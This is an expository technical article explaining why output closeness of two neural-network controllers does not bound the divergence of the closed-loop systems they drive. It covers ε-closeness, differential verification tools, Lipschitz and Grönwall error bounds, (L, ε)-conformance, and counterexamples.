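# Why closeness of two neural networks' outputs does not bound the divergence of the systems they control

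## Feedback loops and what it means for two controllers' outputs to be close

A neural network controller takes measurements of a physical system as input and returns a command to that system, such as the thrust of a rocket engine or the steering angle of a car. Engineers often want to know whether a newer or smaller version of a controller will do what the original did. A common check is to give both networks the same inputs and measure how far apart their outputs are. But each output changes the system, and the changed system supplies the next input, so two networks that nearly agree on every input can still steer the same system to very different states.

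### Plant, controller and loop

Control engineers call the system they control the plant. Its state x is the list of numbers that describes its condition at one moment, and the control input u is the command it receives. Time advances in steps, and a function f gives the next state, x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)). The controller is a function K that maps the current state to a control input, u(t) = K(x(t)).

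A heated room is a small example. Suppose it is 0 °C outdoors, and in each ten-minute step the room's temperature x falls by a tenth and the heater adds u degrees. Then x(t+1) = 0.9·x(t) + u(t). The owner wants 20 °C, and at that temperature the room loses 2 degrees per step. A simple thermostat supplies those 2 degrees plus half the remaining gap, so K(x) = 2 + 0.5·(20 − x). Starting at 15 °C, the room goes to 18, then 19.2, then 19.68. The room and thermostat form a closed loop because each new temperature goes back into the thermostat, and the sequence of temperatures is a trajectory of that loop.

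Böttcher (2025), in *Control of dynamical systems with neural networks*, distinguishes closed-loop control from open-loop control, where the output depends on the time step alone. In one of his open-loop examples, a network sets the fraction of an animal population to harvest in each of ten periods without ever receiving the population's size. In a closed-loop example, a predator-prey simulation, the controller takes the current number of animals as its input and removes some in proportion. If two open-loop harvesting plans differ by at most one percentage point in every period, they will stay that close whatever happens to the population. The outputs of two closed-loop controllers may not stay close, because each controller soon responds to a population that its own earlier outputs have changed.

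Most states have several components, and a norm turns a list of numbers into a single size. Suppose two rocket states differ by 3 metres in height and 4 metres per second in speed. The 1-norm adds the differences and gives 7, the Euclidean norm gives 5, and the Chebyshev norm takes the larger difference, 4. The notation ‖x − y‖ means the distance between x and y in the chosen norm.

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which the function can stretch the distance between two inputs. For the thermostat it is 0.5, because two room temperatures one degree apart produce heater settings half a degree apart. Many neural networks consist of ReLU units, which leave a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. Such a network is made of linear pieces, and its Lipschitz constant on a region is the steepness of the steepest piece there.

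Stability is a property of the whole loop. A loop is stable around a target if trajectories that start near the target stay near it, and engineers usually want them to settle there as well. In the heated room, the gap to 20 °C shrinks to 0.4 of its size at each step. If the thermostat's factor is raised from 0.5 to 2.5 and the heater can also cool, the same room goes from 15 °C to 28 °C and then to 7.2 °C, because each step multiplies the gap by 1.6 and reverses its sign. The plant has not changed, so the plant alone does not determine stability, and neither does the controller alone.

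### Why people compare two controllers

The most common reason to compare two networks is that one is a version of the other that has been retrained on new data or compressed to fit a small device. *SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) describes two standard ways to compress a network for embedded hardware, where memory and power are limited. Quantization stores the network's numbers in a coarser fixed-point format, and pruning removes parts of the network that seem to contribute little. In distillation, or student-teacher training, a smaller network learns to reproduce the outputs of a larger one. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) lists retraining, pruning, student-teacher training and quantization among the known uses of equivalence checking.

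Sometimes the older controller is not a neural network. Engineers trained the networks of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, to replace a very large lookup table. A network can also imitate a controller that solves an optimisation problem at every step and is too slow for the task.

In each case the owner may already have a safety proof for the old loop. Such proofs commonly rely on reachable sets. The reachable set at step i contains every state the loop can be in at that step, given a set of possible initial states. The loop is safe over a period if none of the reachable sets in that period contains an unsafe state. *Neural Network Verification in Control* (Everett, 2021) explains why these sets are hard to compute when the controller is a network. Exact output sets usually require too much computation, so analysts use an outer estimate. Any excess in that estimate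 enlarges the set of possible next states, which is also the set of next inputs to the network, so the excess compounds with each step. An owner who has completed one such analysis has good reason to avoid repeating it for every new version.

Habeeb, Gupta and Prabhakar (2024), in *Approximate Conformance Checking for Closed-Loop Systems With Neural Network Controllers*, describe how the old proof might carry over. Let R be the reachable set of the old loop and U the set of unsafe states. Suppose the reachable sets of the two loops lie within a Hausdorff distance ζ of each other, meaning that every point of either set has a point of the other within ζ. If R is more than ζ away from U, then the new loop is also safe, and we can conclude this without computing its reachable set. The hard part is finding ζ. The closeness of the two networks' outputs does not by itself give ζ, although it can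 be examined without a model of the plant.

### The definition of ε-closeness

Let K₁ and K₂ be two controllers with the same kinds of input and output, let X be a region of states, and let ε be a positive number. The controllers are ε-close on X if

‖K₁(x) − K₂(x)‖ ≤ ε for every x in X.

The literature has several names for this property, including ε-equivalence, differential equivalence, ε-similarity and ε-conformance. Some papers use "less than" instead of "at most", which makes no practical difference.

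ε-closeness is a demanding property because it must hold at every state in X, including states that occur rarely or never in operation.

The definition does not limit the difference between the outputs outside X. For a controller, X should contain every state that either loop may enter, but those states are not known until the loops are analysed. Researchers who test verification tools often choose X on other grounds. In *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks*, Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues (2021) chose input regions of a size that was hard for the basic version of their algorithm. This is a sensible way to stress an algorithm, but the choice does not depend on which states an aircraft enters in flight. Teuber and colleagues (2024) point out that much of the other work on equivalence has proved it only in small neighbourhoods of chosen data points.

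ε has the units of the network's output, so its practical effect depends on the plant. In the rocket-landing model that Habeeb and colleagues use, one unit of network output changes the rocket's speed by 0.1 in a single step. The same ε would have a larger effect on a plant that responds more strongly.

Finally, the definition compares K₁(x) with K₂(x) at the same x. Habeeb's *Reasoning about Safety of Camera-Based Neural Network Controlled Systems* states this condition explicitly, measuring output differences between two networks "given identical inputs". The definition does not by itself bound the difference between K₁ at one state and K₂ at a neighbouring state, which depends on how steeply the controllers' outputs change with the state.

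### Averages, shares and rankings

People also call two networks close on weaker or different evidence, most familiarly a small average error on a data set. Suppose two networks agree exactly on 999 test states and differ by 10 on the last one. Their average difference is 0.01, but they are not ε-close for any ε below 10. Even the largest difference in the data gives only a lower limit for ε, since the networks may differ more at an input between the samples. States recorded from one controller's own trajectories also leave out the states to which the other would lead. Li and colleagues accept in general that accuracy statistics alone are inadequate for safety-critical uses.

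They also think that ε-closeness is too strict. One compressed network may exceed the tolerance on 0.5 percent of inputs and another on 10 percent, and a check that requires agreement everywhere rejects both. Their alternative adds a number γ between 0 and 1, and a pair of networks passes if the outputs differ by at most ε on at least a share γ of the region, measured by volume. This is reasonable for a compressed image classifier but riskier for a controller, because a control loop does not visit all parts of a region equally. A trajectory that settles at a target spends nearly all its time in a tiny part of the volume, and the outputs could differ by more than ε throughout that part while the pair still passes.

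The method behind this certificate can also be loose. SimCert bounds the output difference above and below by linear functions of the input, then applies a probability inequality to those functions. In a one-dimensional illustration, the input x is uniform between −1 and 1, the lower line is 0.09x − 0.45, the upper line is 0.03x + 0.40, and the tolerance is 0.5. The older Hoeffding inequality guarantees agreement with a probability of 0.139, and the Bernstein inequality, which SimCert uses, guarantees 0.236. A direct calculation from the same lines gives about 0.78, since the lower line drops below −0.5 only for x under −0.56. Such inequalities are useful when there are many inputs and direct calculation is harder, but the example shows that a low certified probability may be a poor estimate of the true one.

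Some networks return a score for each available action, and the system carries out the action with the best score. Two such networks are top-1 equivalent on X if they rank the same action first for every x in X. Top-1 equivalence neither implies closeness of outputs nor follows from it. If one network scores two actions 0.50 and 0.49 and the other scores them 0.49 and 0.50, no score differs by more than 0.01, but the networks rank different actions first. If the scores are 10 and 1 from one network and 2 and 1 from the other, both rank the same action first, although its scores differ by 8.

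When the plant receives the chosen action, the controller u = K(x) includes the step that picks the best score, so two networks whose raw scores are ε-close can still produce control inputs that are far apart. If no score differs by more than ε between the networks, a lead of more than 2ε for the best score in one network guarantees the same first choice in the other. Teuber and colleagues use such a margin in a property they call δ-top-1 equivalence, which requires the new network to agree with the old one only on inputs where the old one has a confidence of at least δ. A confidence of 0.9, for instance, implies that the best score leads every other score by at least ln 9, or about 2.2.

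### How a tool certifies ε

Sampling cannot prove ε-closeness, because the region contains infinitely many states. A verifier has to bound the output difference over the whole region. A ReLU network consists of finitely many linear pieces, which makes the problem finite in principle, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of units. Teuber and colleagues proved in 2021 that the problem is coNP-complete. An input where the outputs differ by more than ε refutes closeness and is quick to check, but no known method can quickly prove closeness for every pair of networks that satisfies it.

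Bounding each network's output separately and subtracting the ranges can greatly overestimate the difference between the outputs, because it ignores the fact that both come from the same x. For example, when x is between 0 and 10, K₁(x) = ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 10, and K₂(x) = ReLU(0.98x) lies between 0 and 9.8. Subtracting these ranges allows any difference from −9.8 to 10, but the true difference is 0.02x, which never exceeds 0.2.

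Differential verification keeps that fact by following the difference itself from layer to layer. At the input the difference is exactly zero. In layer k, let h be the output of the first network's previous layer and d the difference between the two networks there. If W and W′ are the weights of the two networks and b and b′ their constant terms, the new difference before the ReLU step is

(W − W′)·h + W′·d + (b − b′).

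The formula adds the difference introduced by this layer to the difference carried over from earlier layers, and both stay small when the weights are similar. At a ReLU, the difference passes through unchanged where both units are certainly positive and becomes zero where both are certainly negative. Where a unit's sign can vary over the region, the tool may have to replace the exact difference with a slightly larger linear enclosure. The proof is complete if the final bound is below ε; otherwise, the tool splits the region and tries again on the parts.

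ReluDiff (2020) introduced this idea with symbolic intervals, which are upper and lower bounds that are linear functions of the input. Geometric path enumeration (2021) passes a set of inputs through the first network, splitting the set wherever the input to a ReLU unit can change sign, then does the same to each part with the second network. Both networks are linear on each final part, so finding the largest difference there is a routine optimisation. A 2022 encoding for SMT solvers expresses both networks, and the claim that their outputs differ by more than ε, as one system of logical and arithmetic constraints. If the solver proves that the constraints have no solution, the networks are ε-close.

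In their 2021 experiments, Teuber and colleagues trained a smaller student network to imitate one of the original ACAS Xu networks, which has five inputs. Their tool proved the pair equivalent at ε = 0.05 in about 109 seconds. An earlier method based on integer programming took 320 seconds on this pair and reached its three-hour limit on the other three ACAS Xu pairs. The student was not equivalent to its original at ε = 0.005, so the largest difference between their scores on the chosen region lies somewhere between 0.005 and 0.05. Knowing this range is not enough to tell whether the two networks ever recommend different manoeuvres, let alone where two aircraft would end up after following them for a minute.

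The same experiments show that the choice of tool depends partly on why the two networks are being compared. ReluDiff was quick when the networks differed only in the numerical precision of their weights, which left an average weight difference of about 0.00009. On retrained networks the average difference was about 0.48, and ReluDiff became much slower and timed out at tight tolerances. Retraining can change a network's weights a lot while barely changing its behaviour, so a method that relies on similar weights loses its advantage. Owners who retrain a controller on fresh data may well have this problem.

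VeryDiff, the tool Teuber and colleagues presented in 2024, is the natural starting point for current work. It replaces symbolic intervals with zonotopes, sets formed by stretching, shearing and shifting a box, which can be passed through the linear part of a layer without losing precision. VeryDiff computes one zonotope for each network and another for the difference between them. Teuber and colleagues report median speed-ups of more than 10 times in eight of nine comparisons for ε-equivalence, and more than 300 times against the general-purpose verifier α,β-CROWN on pruned networks for classifying particle jets at CERN. They also found that tracking the difference does not help to prove ordinary top-1 equivalence, and they argue that no refinement of the method would change this.

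Work from 2026 extends this approach. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026) adapts VeryDiff to compare a network with a version whose activation functions are polynomials, which suit computation on encrypted data. SimCert handles pruned networks by putting a zero in place of each missing unit, so that the two networks' layers line up again. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) extends VeryDiff's zonotopes from equivalence to robustness, which concerns how a network's output responds to a change in its input. That paper notes that when checking equivalence, both networks receive the same input, so the analysis starts from a difference of zero. The same-input condition is therefore part of the algorithm as well as the definition of equivalence, and it gives these tools much of their precision.

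### The same input only once

In a closed loop, the two networks are guaranteed the same input for only one step. Habeeb and colleagues credit an earlier 2024 paper by Habeeb and Prabhakar with the observation that ε-closeness is not well suited to bounding the distance between two closed loops, and explain why. If both loops start from the same state, both networks receive the same input in the first iteration. Their outputs may then differ by up to ε. If they do, the plant reaches a different state in each loop, and the networks receive different inputs from the second iteration on.

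In the heated room, suppose a second thermostat always supplies 0.1 degrees more than the first, so that the two are 0.1-close at every temperature. Both rooms start at 15 °C, and the thermostats supply 4.5 and 4.6 degrees, which brings the rooms to 18.0 and 18.1 °C. The next step depends on the first thermostat's output at 18.0 and the second's at 18.1, but ε-closeness only limits the difference between their outputs at the same temperature. Habeeb and colleagues address this with a broader notion, (L, ε)-conformance, which also limits the output difference for unequal inputs.

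## How a small output difference grows from step to step

The two heated rooms are 0.1 °C apart after one step. How that gap changes afterwards depends on the whole control loop, not only on the difference between the thermostats.

### Three steps in the heated room

With the first thermostat, the room's temperature follows x(t+1) = 0.4·x(t) + 12, and with the second it follows x(t+1) = 0.4·x(t) + 12.1. After the second step the two temperatures are 19.2 and 19.34 °C, and after the third they are 19.68 and 19.836 °C. The gap between them is 0.1 °C after the first step, 0.14 °C after the second and 0.156 °C after the third.

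In the first loop, each new gap is 0.4 times the old one plus 0.1 from the difference between the thermostats. A gap of 0.1 degrees therefore becomes 0.04 + 0.1 = 0.14 at the second step and 0.056 + 0.1 = 0.156 at the third. Both the factor and the added amount stay the same, so the gap approaches 0.1/0.6, or about 0.167 degrees.

After the first step, the heaters' outputs differ by less than 0.1 degrees. In the third step, the first thermostat supplies 2.4 degrees and the second 2.43. The gap is this small because the second thermostat responds to its room already being warmer. The feedback in this loop counteracts the difference, but in a loop that amplifies gaps, the two controllers' actual outputs can soon differ by far more than ε.

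### The error recursion

The same split works for any plant. Let F₁(x) = f(x, K₁(x)) be the function that moves the first loop forward by one step. Let x₁(t) and x₂(t) be the states of the two loops, and let d(t) = ‖x₂(t) − x₁(t)‖ be the divergence between them. Both loops start from the same state, so d(0) = 0. Adding and subtracting F₁(x₂(t)) gives

x₂(t+1) − x₁(t+1) = [F₁(x₂(t)) − F₁(x₁(t))] + [f(x₂(t), K₂(x₂(t))) − f(x₂(t), K₁(x₂(t)))].

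The first bracket contains the old difference, carried forward by the first loop. If L_c is the Lipschitz constant of F₁, this bracket is at most L_c·d(t). In the second bracket both controllers act at the same state, x₂(t), so ε-closeness applies and their outputs differ by at most ε. The plant turns that into a state difference of at most L_u·ε, where L_u is its sensitivity to the control input, meaning the largest change in the next state per unit change in u. Together,

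d(t+1) ≤ L_c·d(t) + L_u·ε.

Applying this repeatedly from d(0) = 0 gives L_u·ε after one step, L_u·ε·(1 + L_c) after two and L_u·ε·(1 + L_c + L_c²) after three. This is a geometric series, and for L_c ≠ 1 its sum is

d(t) ≤ L_u·ε·(L_c^t − 1)/(L_c − 1).

In the heated room, L_u = 1, ε = 0.1 and L_c = 0.4, so the formula gives exactly the gaps of 0.1, 0.14 and 0.156.

The formula applies only if L_c and L_u hold wherever the two loops go and the controllers are ε-close at every state the second loop visits. The bound can help check this, because if the first trajectory stays further from the edge of the region X than the bound at each step, the second trajectory cannot have left X.

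*Identification of nonlinear controllers from data* (2013) compares a loop under an original controller with one under a learned copy, and writes the exact deviation at the next step as a function of the current deviation and the original loop's current output. The recursion above replaces that function with a single number, L_c, which must be large enough for the worst state the loops might reach. This makes the recursion easy to use but is also one source of the looseness discussed below.

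### Below, at and above one

What the bound does over time depends on L_c. Suppose L_u·ε is 0.01, so that each step adds at most a hundredth.

| L_c | Bound after 10 steps | Bound after 100 steps | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.065 | 0.100 | never exceeds 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 | grows by 0.01 per step |
| 1.1 | 0.159 | 1,378 | grows by about 10 percent per step |

When L_c is below 1, each step shrinks the differences left by earlier steps, and the divergence never exceeds L_u·ε/(1 − L_c). This limit is proportional to ε, so output closeness does bound the divergence in this case. The limit can still be large if L_c is near 1. At L_c = 0.99, it is 100 times L_u·ε.

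When L_c equals 1, the difference introduced at each step may persist in full, and the bound is t·L_u·ε. When L_c is greater than 1, early differences contribute most to the bound because the loop may have amplified them at every later step.

In that last case, making the controllers closer has only a limited effect. At L_c = 1.1, the bound reaches a given large value about 24 steps later with each tenfold reduction in ε. Doubling the horizon of a guarantee by retraining the network to a smaller error may therefore require reducing the error by many orders of magnitude.

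Over a fixed number of steps, though, the bound is proportional to ε for any value of L_c, so a small enough ε keeps the divergence within any given tolerance over those steps. But when L_c is 1 or more, the bound does not provide a single ε that works for every number of steps.

In *Safety Verification of Output Feedback Controllers for Nonlinear Systems*, Lesser and Abate (2016) compared a control law that receives the true state with the same law fed by an observer, a subsystem that estimates the state from partial measurements. They showed that the observer can be tuned to keep the two trajectories within any desired distance of each other. Unless the controller is assumed to stabilise the plant, this result holds only for finite horizons. They used the distance to tighten the safety constraint, so that a controller designed for the true state remains safe with the estimate.

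### The same bound in continuous time

Physicists and engineers often describe a plant by its rate of change, ẋ = f(x, u), instead of by steps. The argument is nearly the same. If the controllers are ε-close, the distance between the two states grows at a rate of at most Λ·d(t) + L_u·ε, where

Λ = L_x + L_u·L.

Here L_x is the sensitivity of f to the state and L is the Lipschitz constant of one of the controllers. Grönwall's inequality, a standard result about differential equations, then applies. It states that a quantity which starts at zero and never grows faster than this rate stays at or below the solution of the equation in which it grows at exactly this rate. That solution gives

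d(t) ≤ L_u·ε·(e^(Λt) − 1)/Λ.

If Λ is zero the bound is L_u·ε·t. The exponential e^(Λt) takes the place of L_c^t in the step-by-step formula.

*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives a recent proof of this bound and of its discrete-time version. The paper studies controllers that keep a safety margin against errors in the model of the plant. Its method estimates the size of those errors from recorded runs and sets the margin accordingly, which produces a new controller. But the new controller produces different runs, on which the model errors may be larger. The paper uses the bound on the divergence to limit this increase.

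In the method of Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues, a change in the margin can change the largest model error on a run by at most κ times as much. Here κ is the controller's sensitivity to the margin multiplied by a constant from the Grönwall bound. Their proof that repeated updates bring the margin close to a fixed value requires κ to be below 1/3. The constant grows exponentially with the length of the run, so κ can exceed 1/3 on a long enough run even if the controller responds weakly to the margin. The researchers acknowledge that the constant can be conservative for long runs and suggest estimating it from data instead.

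An earlier and slightly weaker form of the bound is in Ferlez and Shoukry (2021), in *Assured Neural Network Architectures for Control and Identification of Nonlinear Systems*. Their question was how large a ReLU network must be before some choice of its weights is certain to control a given plant. They assume that an unknown controller already meets the specification with a margin δ to spare, and they look for a network whose outputs stay within μ of that controller's. Over a sampling period τ, the states of the two loops then differ by at most

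L_u·μ·τ·e^((L_x + L_u·L)τ),

and this must be less than δ. With all three constants equal to 1, a period of one time unit requires μ to be below about δ/7.4. A period of two time units requires μ below about δ/109. In their construction the number of linear pieces grows roughly as 1/μ raised to the number of state variables, so for a plant with two state variables the longer period calls for some 200 times as many pieces.

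Ferlez and Shoukry avoid the exponential growth over a long run by applying the bound to one sampling period at a time. They require the original controller to meet the specification even if every sampled state is off by up to δ. In each period, they compare the two controllers starting from the same state, the current state of the network's loop. Each period of the network's loop is then like a slightly disturbed period of the original loop, so the specification still holds. The result guarantees only the specification, so the two trajectories may still drift apart within what it permits.

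The two proofs add and subtract different terms. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues apply closeness along the new controller's trajectory and use the old controller's Lipschitz constant. Ferlez and Shoukry apply closeness along the old controller's trajectory, which they know stays inside the region, and use the new controller's Lipschitz constant. Both proofs are valid, but when the only evidence of closeness comes from states that the old controller visited, the second is the one that applies, provided someone has checked the new controller's Lipschitz constant.

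The continuous-time bound also grows forever, even for a plant that settles on its own, because Λ is a sum of sensitivities and can never be negative. The discrete bound does not always have this defect. For example, if the plant is ẋ = −x + u, and one controller always returns 0 while another always returns ε, the true divergence is ε·(1 − e^(−t)), which never reaches ε. But the Lipschitz constant L_x is 1, because it measures the size of the slope −1 and ignores its sign, so the bound is ε·(e^t − 1), or about 147ε after five time units.

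### Closeness at unequal inputs

The recursion needs ε-closeness for the fresh difference and a Lipschitz constant for the old one. Habeeb and colleagues combine the two in one property. The controllers K₁ and K₂ are (L, ε)-conformant on a region if

‖K₁(x₁) − K₂(x₂)‖ ≤ L·‖x₁ − x₂‖ + ε for every x₁ and x₂ in the region.

When x₁ = x₂, the condition reduces to ε-closeness. When the inputs differ, the permitted output difference grows linearly with the distance between them. Habeeb and colleagues based the condition on linear controllers. If two linear controllers have nearly the same coefficients, the output of one at a given state differs from the output of the other at a second state by at most a multiple of the distance between the states, plus a small remainder.

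Any ε-close pair already has the property if one of the controllers has Lipschitz constant L. To see this, insert K₁(x₂) between the two outputs:

‖K₁(x₁) − K₂(x₂)‖ ≤ ‖K₁(x₁) − K₁(x₂)‖ + ‖K₁(x₂) − K₂(x₂)‖ ≤ L·‖x₁ − x₂‖ + ε.

Ferlez and Shoukry used the same inequality in their 2021 proof without naming the property. Every ReLU network has a finite Lipschitz constant, so every ε-close pair of ReLU networks is (L, ε)-conformant for some L. The definition of conformance specifies L, which ε-closeness does not, and the bound on the divergence requires it.

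The definition is slightly looser than closeness combined with a Lipschitz constant. Suppose both controllers are the same function, 0.01·sin(1000x). Its steepest slope is 10, so a bound based on the Lipschitz constant has to use L = 10. Any two values of this function differ by at most 0.02, so the pair is also (L, 0.02)-conformant for every positive L. A steep but tiny ripple can therefore count towards ε instead of L, which often gives a tighter bound over a long run.

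#### The theorem and its proof

Habeeb and colleagues prove their bound for linear plants, x(t+1) = A·x(t) + B·u(t), where A and B are matrices. The norm ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A can stretch a vector. They use the 1-norm, for which ‖A‖ is the largest sum of absolute values in any column. If the controllers are (L, ε)-conformant and both loops start from the same state, their Theorem 1 states that

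d(k) ≤ ‖B‖·ε·(1 − h^k)/(1 − h), with h = ‖A‖ + ‖B‖·L,

after k steps. If h equals 1, the bound is k·‖B‖·ε.

The proof follows the recursion. After one more step, the difference between the states is A times the old state difference plus B times the difference between the control inputs. Its size is at most ‖A‖·d(k) plus ‖B‖ times the size of the input difference. Conformance limits the latter to L·d(k) + ε, so

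d(k+1) ≤ ‖A‖·d(k) + ‖B‖·(L·d(k) + ε) = h·d(k) + ‖B‖·ε,

and the geometric series does the rest. For a linear plant ‖B‖ is L_u. The difference from the earlier formula is in the growth factor, where h replaces L_c. If L is the Lipschitz constant of the first controller, h is never smaller than L_c, and it can be much larger.

The theorem does not guarantee that the loops stay within ε of each other. Habeeb and colleagues contrast it with approximate bisimulation, an older relation between dynamical systems in which two related states are within ε of each other and stay within ε after every transition. They consider this too strong for two neural networks, because it amounts to requiring the networks' outputs to be within ε of each other whenever their inputs are.

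#### Checking the property

To test a pair of networks, Habeeb and colleagues join them into one larger network that takes two states and returns the distance δ between the states and the distance γ between the two networks' outputs. The absolute difference between two numbers a and b is ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a), so the combined network can compute both distances with ReLU units. If one network has fewer layers, they add layers to it that pass values on unchanged. A verification tool called nnenum then searches for a pair of states with γ ≥ L·δ + ε. If the tool proves that none exists, the networks are conformant.

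In tests, the tool usually refuted conformance within seconds. Proving conformance took longer, and the time increased with the size of the networks. L and ε had little effect on the time for conformant pairs. For eight pairs of small aircraft collision-avoidance networks, each with five hidden layers of 20 units, every check finished within a second.

The combined network has twice as many inputs as either controller, and its two input states vary independently, so tools such as VeryDiff can no longer start from a difference of zero.

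A pair may be conformant for many combinations of L and ε, since a larger ε can make up for a smaller L. Habeeb and colleagues found that the smallest L gave the tightest bound in their experiment, which used a plant with ‖A‖ = 0.5 and ‖B‖ = 0.4. By the formula, the bound on that plant can never exceed 4ε when L = 1 and about 1.33ε when L = 0.5. Over a long run, reducing L from 1 to 0.5 therefore tightens the bound unless ε has to more than triple. After a single step, however, the bound is ‖B‖·ε regardless of L, so any increase in ε loosens it.

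### The rocket-landing example

The main example in Habeeb and colleagues' paper is a rocket landing. The rocket's state is its height p and downward speed v. In each step of 0.001 time units, the height falls by 0.001·v and the thrust u reduces the speed by 0.1·u. In the 1-norm, this gives ‖A‖ = 1.001 and ‖B‖ = 0.1. They trained five networks with two to six hidden layers by reinforcement learning and compared the resulting loops, starting from a height of 60 and a speed of 40.

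The theoretical bound uses L = 1 and ε = 2. Each step then multiplies the existing divergence, which is the difference in height plus the difference in speed, by at most 1.001 + 0.1 = 1.101 and adds at most 0.2. The bound is 3.2 after 10 steps and about 30,000 after 100. At its initial speed the rocket falls only about 4 units in 100 steps, so a bound of 30,000 is useless for any decision about it.

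The growth factor exceeds 1 whatever the value of L, because ‖A‖ alone exceeds 1. This holds for every conformant pair, even two controllers that hardly respond to the state. Habeeb and colleagues therefore added a second plant, in which the height and speed each shrink to 0.8 of their value per step before the other terms apply. This plant is not a realistic rocket, but it allows a growth factor below 1. With the same L and ε, the factor is 0.901, and the bound is 1.31 after 10 steps and never exceeds 2.02.

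When the loops were run, the measured divergence between their states was smaller than the bound in every case, and considerably smaller according to the paper. The gap between the bound and the measurements was narrower on the second plant, where the growth factor is below 1. The measurements come from a single starting state, so they show that the bound was far above the actual divergence on those runs, but not the largest divergence that the pairs could produce.

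This looseness limits the transfer of safety proofs, because a proof carries over only while the bound is smaller than the distance between the old reachable sets and the unsafe states. If that distance were 5, the old proof would carry over for 13 steps on the first plant, where the bound passes 5 at the fourteenth step. According to the paper, any practical transfer of proofs will need tighter bounds.

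### Why the bound can be so far off

Feedback often works by cancelling the plant's own growth. The formula for h does not account for this cancellation because it adds the norm of the plant to the norm of the feedback.

A plant with a single state shows the effect most clearly. Let x(t+1) = 1.2·x(t) + u(t), so that without control any deviation from zero grows by 20 percent per step. The first controller is K₁(x) = −0.7x, and the second is K₂(x) = −0.7x + ε. The first loop is x(t+1) = 0.5·x(t), which halves the state at each step. The second is x(t+1) = 0.5·x(t) + ε. The divergence between them obeys d(t+1) = 0.5·d(t) + ε, so

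d(t) = 2ε·(1 − 0.5^t),

which stays below 2ε forever.

The theorem gives a very different figure for the same pair. With ‖A‖ = 1.2, ‖B‖ = 1 and L = 0.7, the growth factor ‖A‖ + ‖B‖L is 1.9. The bound is ε·(1.9¹⁰ − 1)/0.9, or about 680ε, after 10 steps and more than 400,000ε after 20.

Reversing the sign of the feedback changes the controllers to 0.7x and 0.7x + ε. The norms, L and ε are unchanged, but the feedback now adds to the plant's growth. Each loop multiplies its state by 1.9 at each step, and the true divergence after 10 steps is 680ε, which equals the theorem's bound. Any bound that uses only ‖A‖, ‖B‖, L and ε must hold for both pairs of controllers, so the theorem cannot be improved without more information about the loop, in this case the sign of the feedback.

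In the first pair, the geometric formula gives the true divergence exactly if we replace h with L_c, which is 0.5, the slope of the loop as a whole. For a linear plant with a ReLU controller, calculating L_c is realistic on small problems because the closed loop, like the network, consists of linear pieces, and one can combine the plant and the controller on each piece before taking the norm. This requires a model of the plant, but the theorem already requires one.

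Combining the plant and controller first does not always tighten the bound much. For example, the first rocket plant could use the controller u = v − p, which makes the speed follow the height, so that the rocket slows down as it nears the ground. This controller has Lipschitz constant 1 in the 1-norm, the value used in the rocket experiment. A gap of 1 in height persists into the next step and also creates a gap of 0.1 in speed, so the total gap is 1.1. L_c is therefore 1.1, only slightly below the theorem's 1.101. If a second controller always returns 2 more than the first, the bound based on L_c is about 27,600 after 100 steps.

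The true divergence between these two loops never exceeds 2.02. Any gap between them combines two patterns, one shrinking by about 10 percent per step and the other by about 0.1 percent. The sum of the height and speed gaps, which is the 1-norm, can rise only temporarily, as one pattern turns into the other. The formula takes its growth factor from this temporary rise and applies it at every step. A distance better suited to the loop would give a factor below 1. Finding such a distance is a common way to prove incremental stability, meaning that the effect of a past disturbance fades.

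In nonlinear loops, the bound can also be too large because L_c is the steepest slope anywhere in the region. For example, a loop with L_u = 1 might triple small gaps inside one narrow band of states and halve them everywhere else. If both trajectories cross the band together in a single step, the gap between them may rise from 2ε to 7ε and then fall back towards 2ε. Using L_c = 3 at every step gives a bound of more than 29,000ε after 10 steps. Using the local slope at each step avoids this overestimate, but requires knowing which states the loops visit.

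In three of these examples the bound grows without limit while the loops stay close, and in the pair with reversed feedback it grows because the loops separate. We therefore cannot tell from a growing upper bound alone whether the loops separate. Proving that two close controllers lead to distant states requires a lower bound or an explicit pair of loops, such as two that start near an unstable state and leave it in opposite directions.

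## Arbitrarily close controllers whose loops end far apart

In each pair of loops below, the two controllers' outputs differ by at most ε, but the loops end far apart however small ε > 0 is.

### What fails and what does not

It matters whether an engineer chooses ε before or after the other quantities. If the engineer first fixes the number of steps, a tolerance for the divergence, and a plant and controller with finite Lipschitz constants, the growth formula gives an ε small enough to keep the divergence within that tolerance.

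If the engineer has to choose ε first, the guarantee no longer holds, because no ε is small enough for all plants, and on many plants no ε is small enough for all time. A bound that depends on ε alone can fail after a single step. On the plant x(t+1) = b·u(t), a controller that always returns 0 and one that always returns ε lead to states bε apart, and b can be arbitrarily large. Even if the plant's next state can change by at most one unit per unit of control input, the bound can fail after two steps. On x(t+1) = a·x(t) + u(t), the same two controllers, from the same starting state, lead to states (1 + a)·ε apart after two steps, and a can be arbitrarily large.

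### Drift and growth

The plant x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) adds each command to the state. Let the first controller always return 0 and the second always return ε. Both are neural networks with every weight zero and an output bias of 0 or ε. After t steps from the same start, the states are tε apart. If ε is 0.001, they are 0.1 apart after 100 steps and 1,000 apart after a million.

On the plant x(t+1) = 1.1·x(t) + u(t), the loops with the same two controllers separate much faster. Both loops start at 0. The first stays there, and the second reaches about 138 after 100 steps.

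Neither controller does anything to stabilise the plant in these examples. A working controller would counteract the drift in the first plant and the growth in the second, so a small offset would have only a small effect. The examples refute a bound for all loops, but they do not rule out a bound for loops that settle.

### Two loops that settle in different places

Without control, the plant dx/dt = x − x³ + u has stable resting points at −1 and +1 and an unstable one at 0. One controller always returns +ε/2 and the other always returns −ε/2, so they are ε-close at every state. Both loops start at 0.

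In the first loop, the state rises from 0 and settles at about 1 + ε/4. In the second, it falls and settles at about −1 − ε/4. The final divergence is therefore slightly more than 2 for any small ε, and making the controllers closer does not bring it below 2.

A smaller ε only delays the separation. Near 0 the cubic term is negligible, so the first state grows roughly as (ε/2)·(e^t − 1) and takes roughly ln(1/ε) time units to leave the neighbourhood of 0. The two states are 1 apart after about 7.1 time units if ε is a thousandth, 14.0 if it is a millionth and 20.9 if it is a billionth.

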